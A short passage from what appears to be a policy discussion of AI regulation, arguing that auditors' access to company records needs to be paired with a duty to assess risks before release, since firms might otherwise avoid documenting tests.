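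Compulsory access could also make companies more cautious about what they write down. A company may avoid running a test that would reveal a problem if an auditor or a court could obtain the results. The duty to assess risks before release is therefore as important as the audit, because a right to see documents is of little use if the company hasn't produced any.
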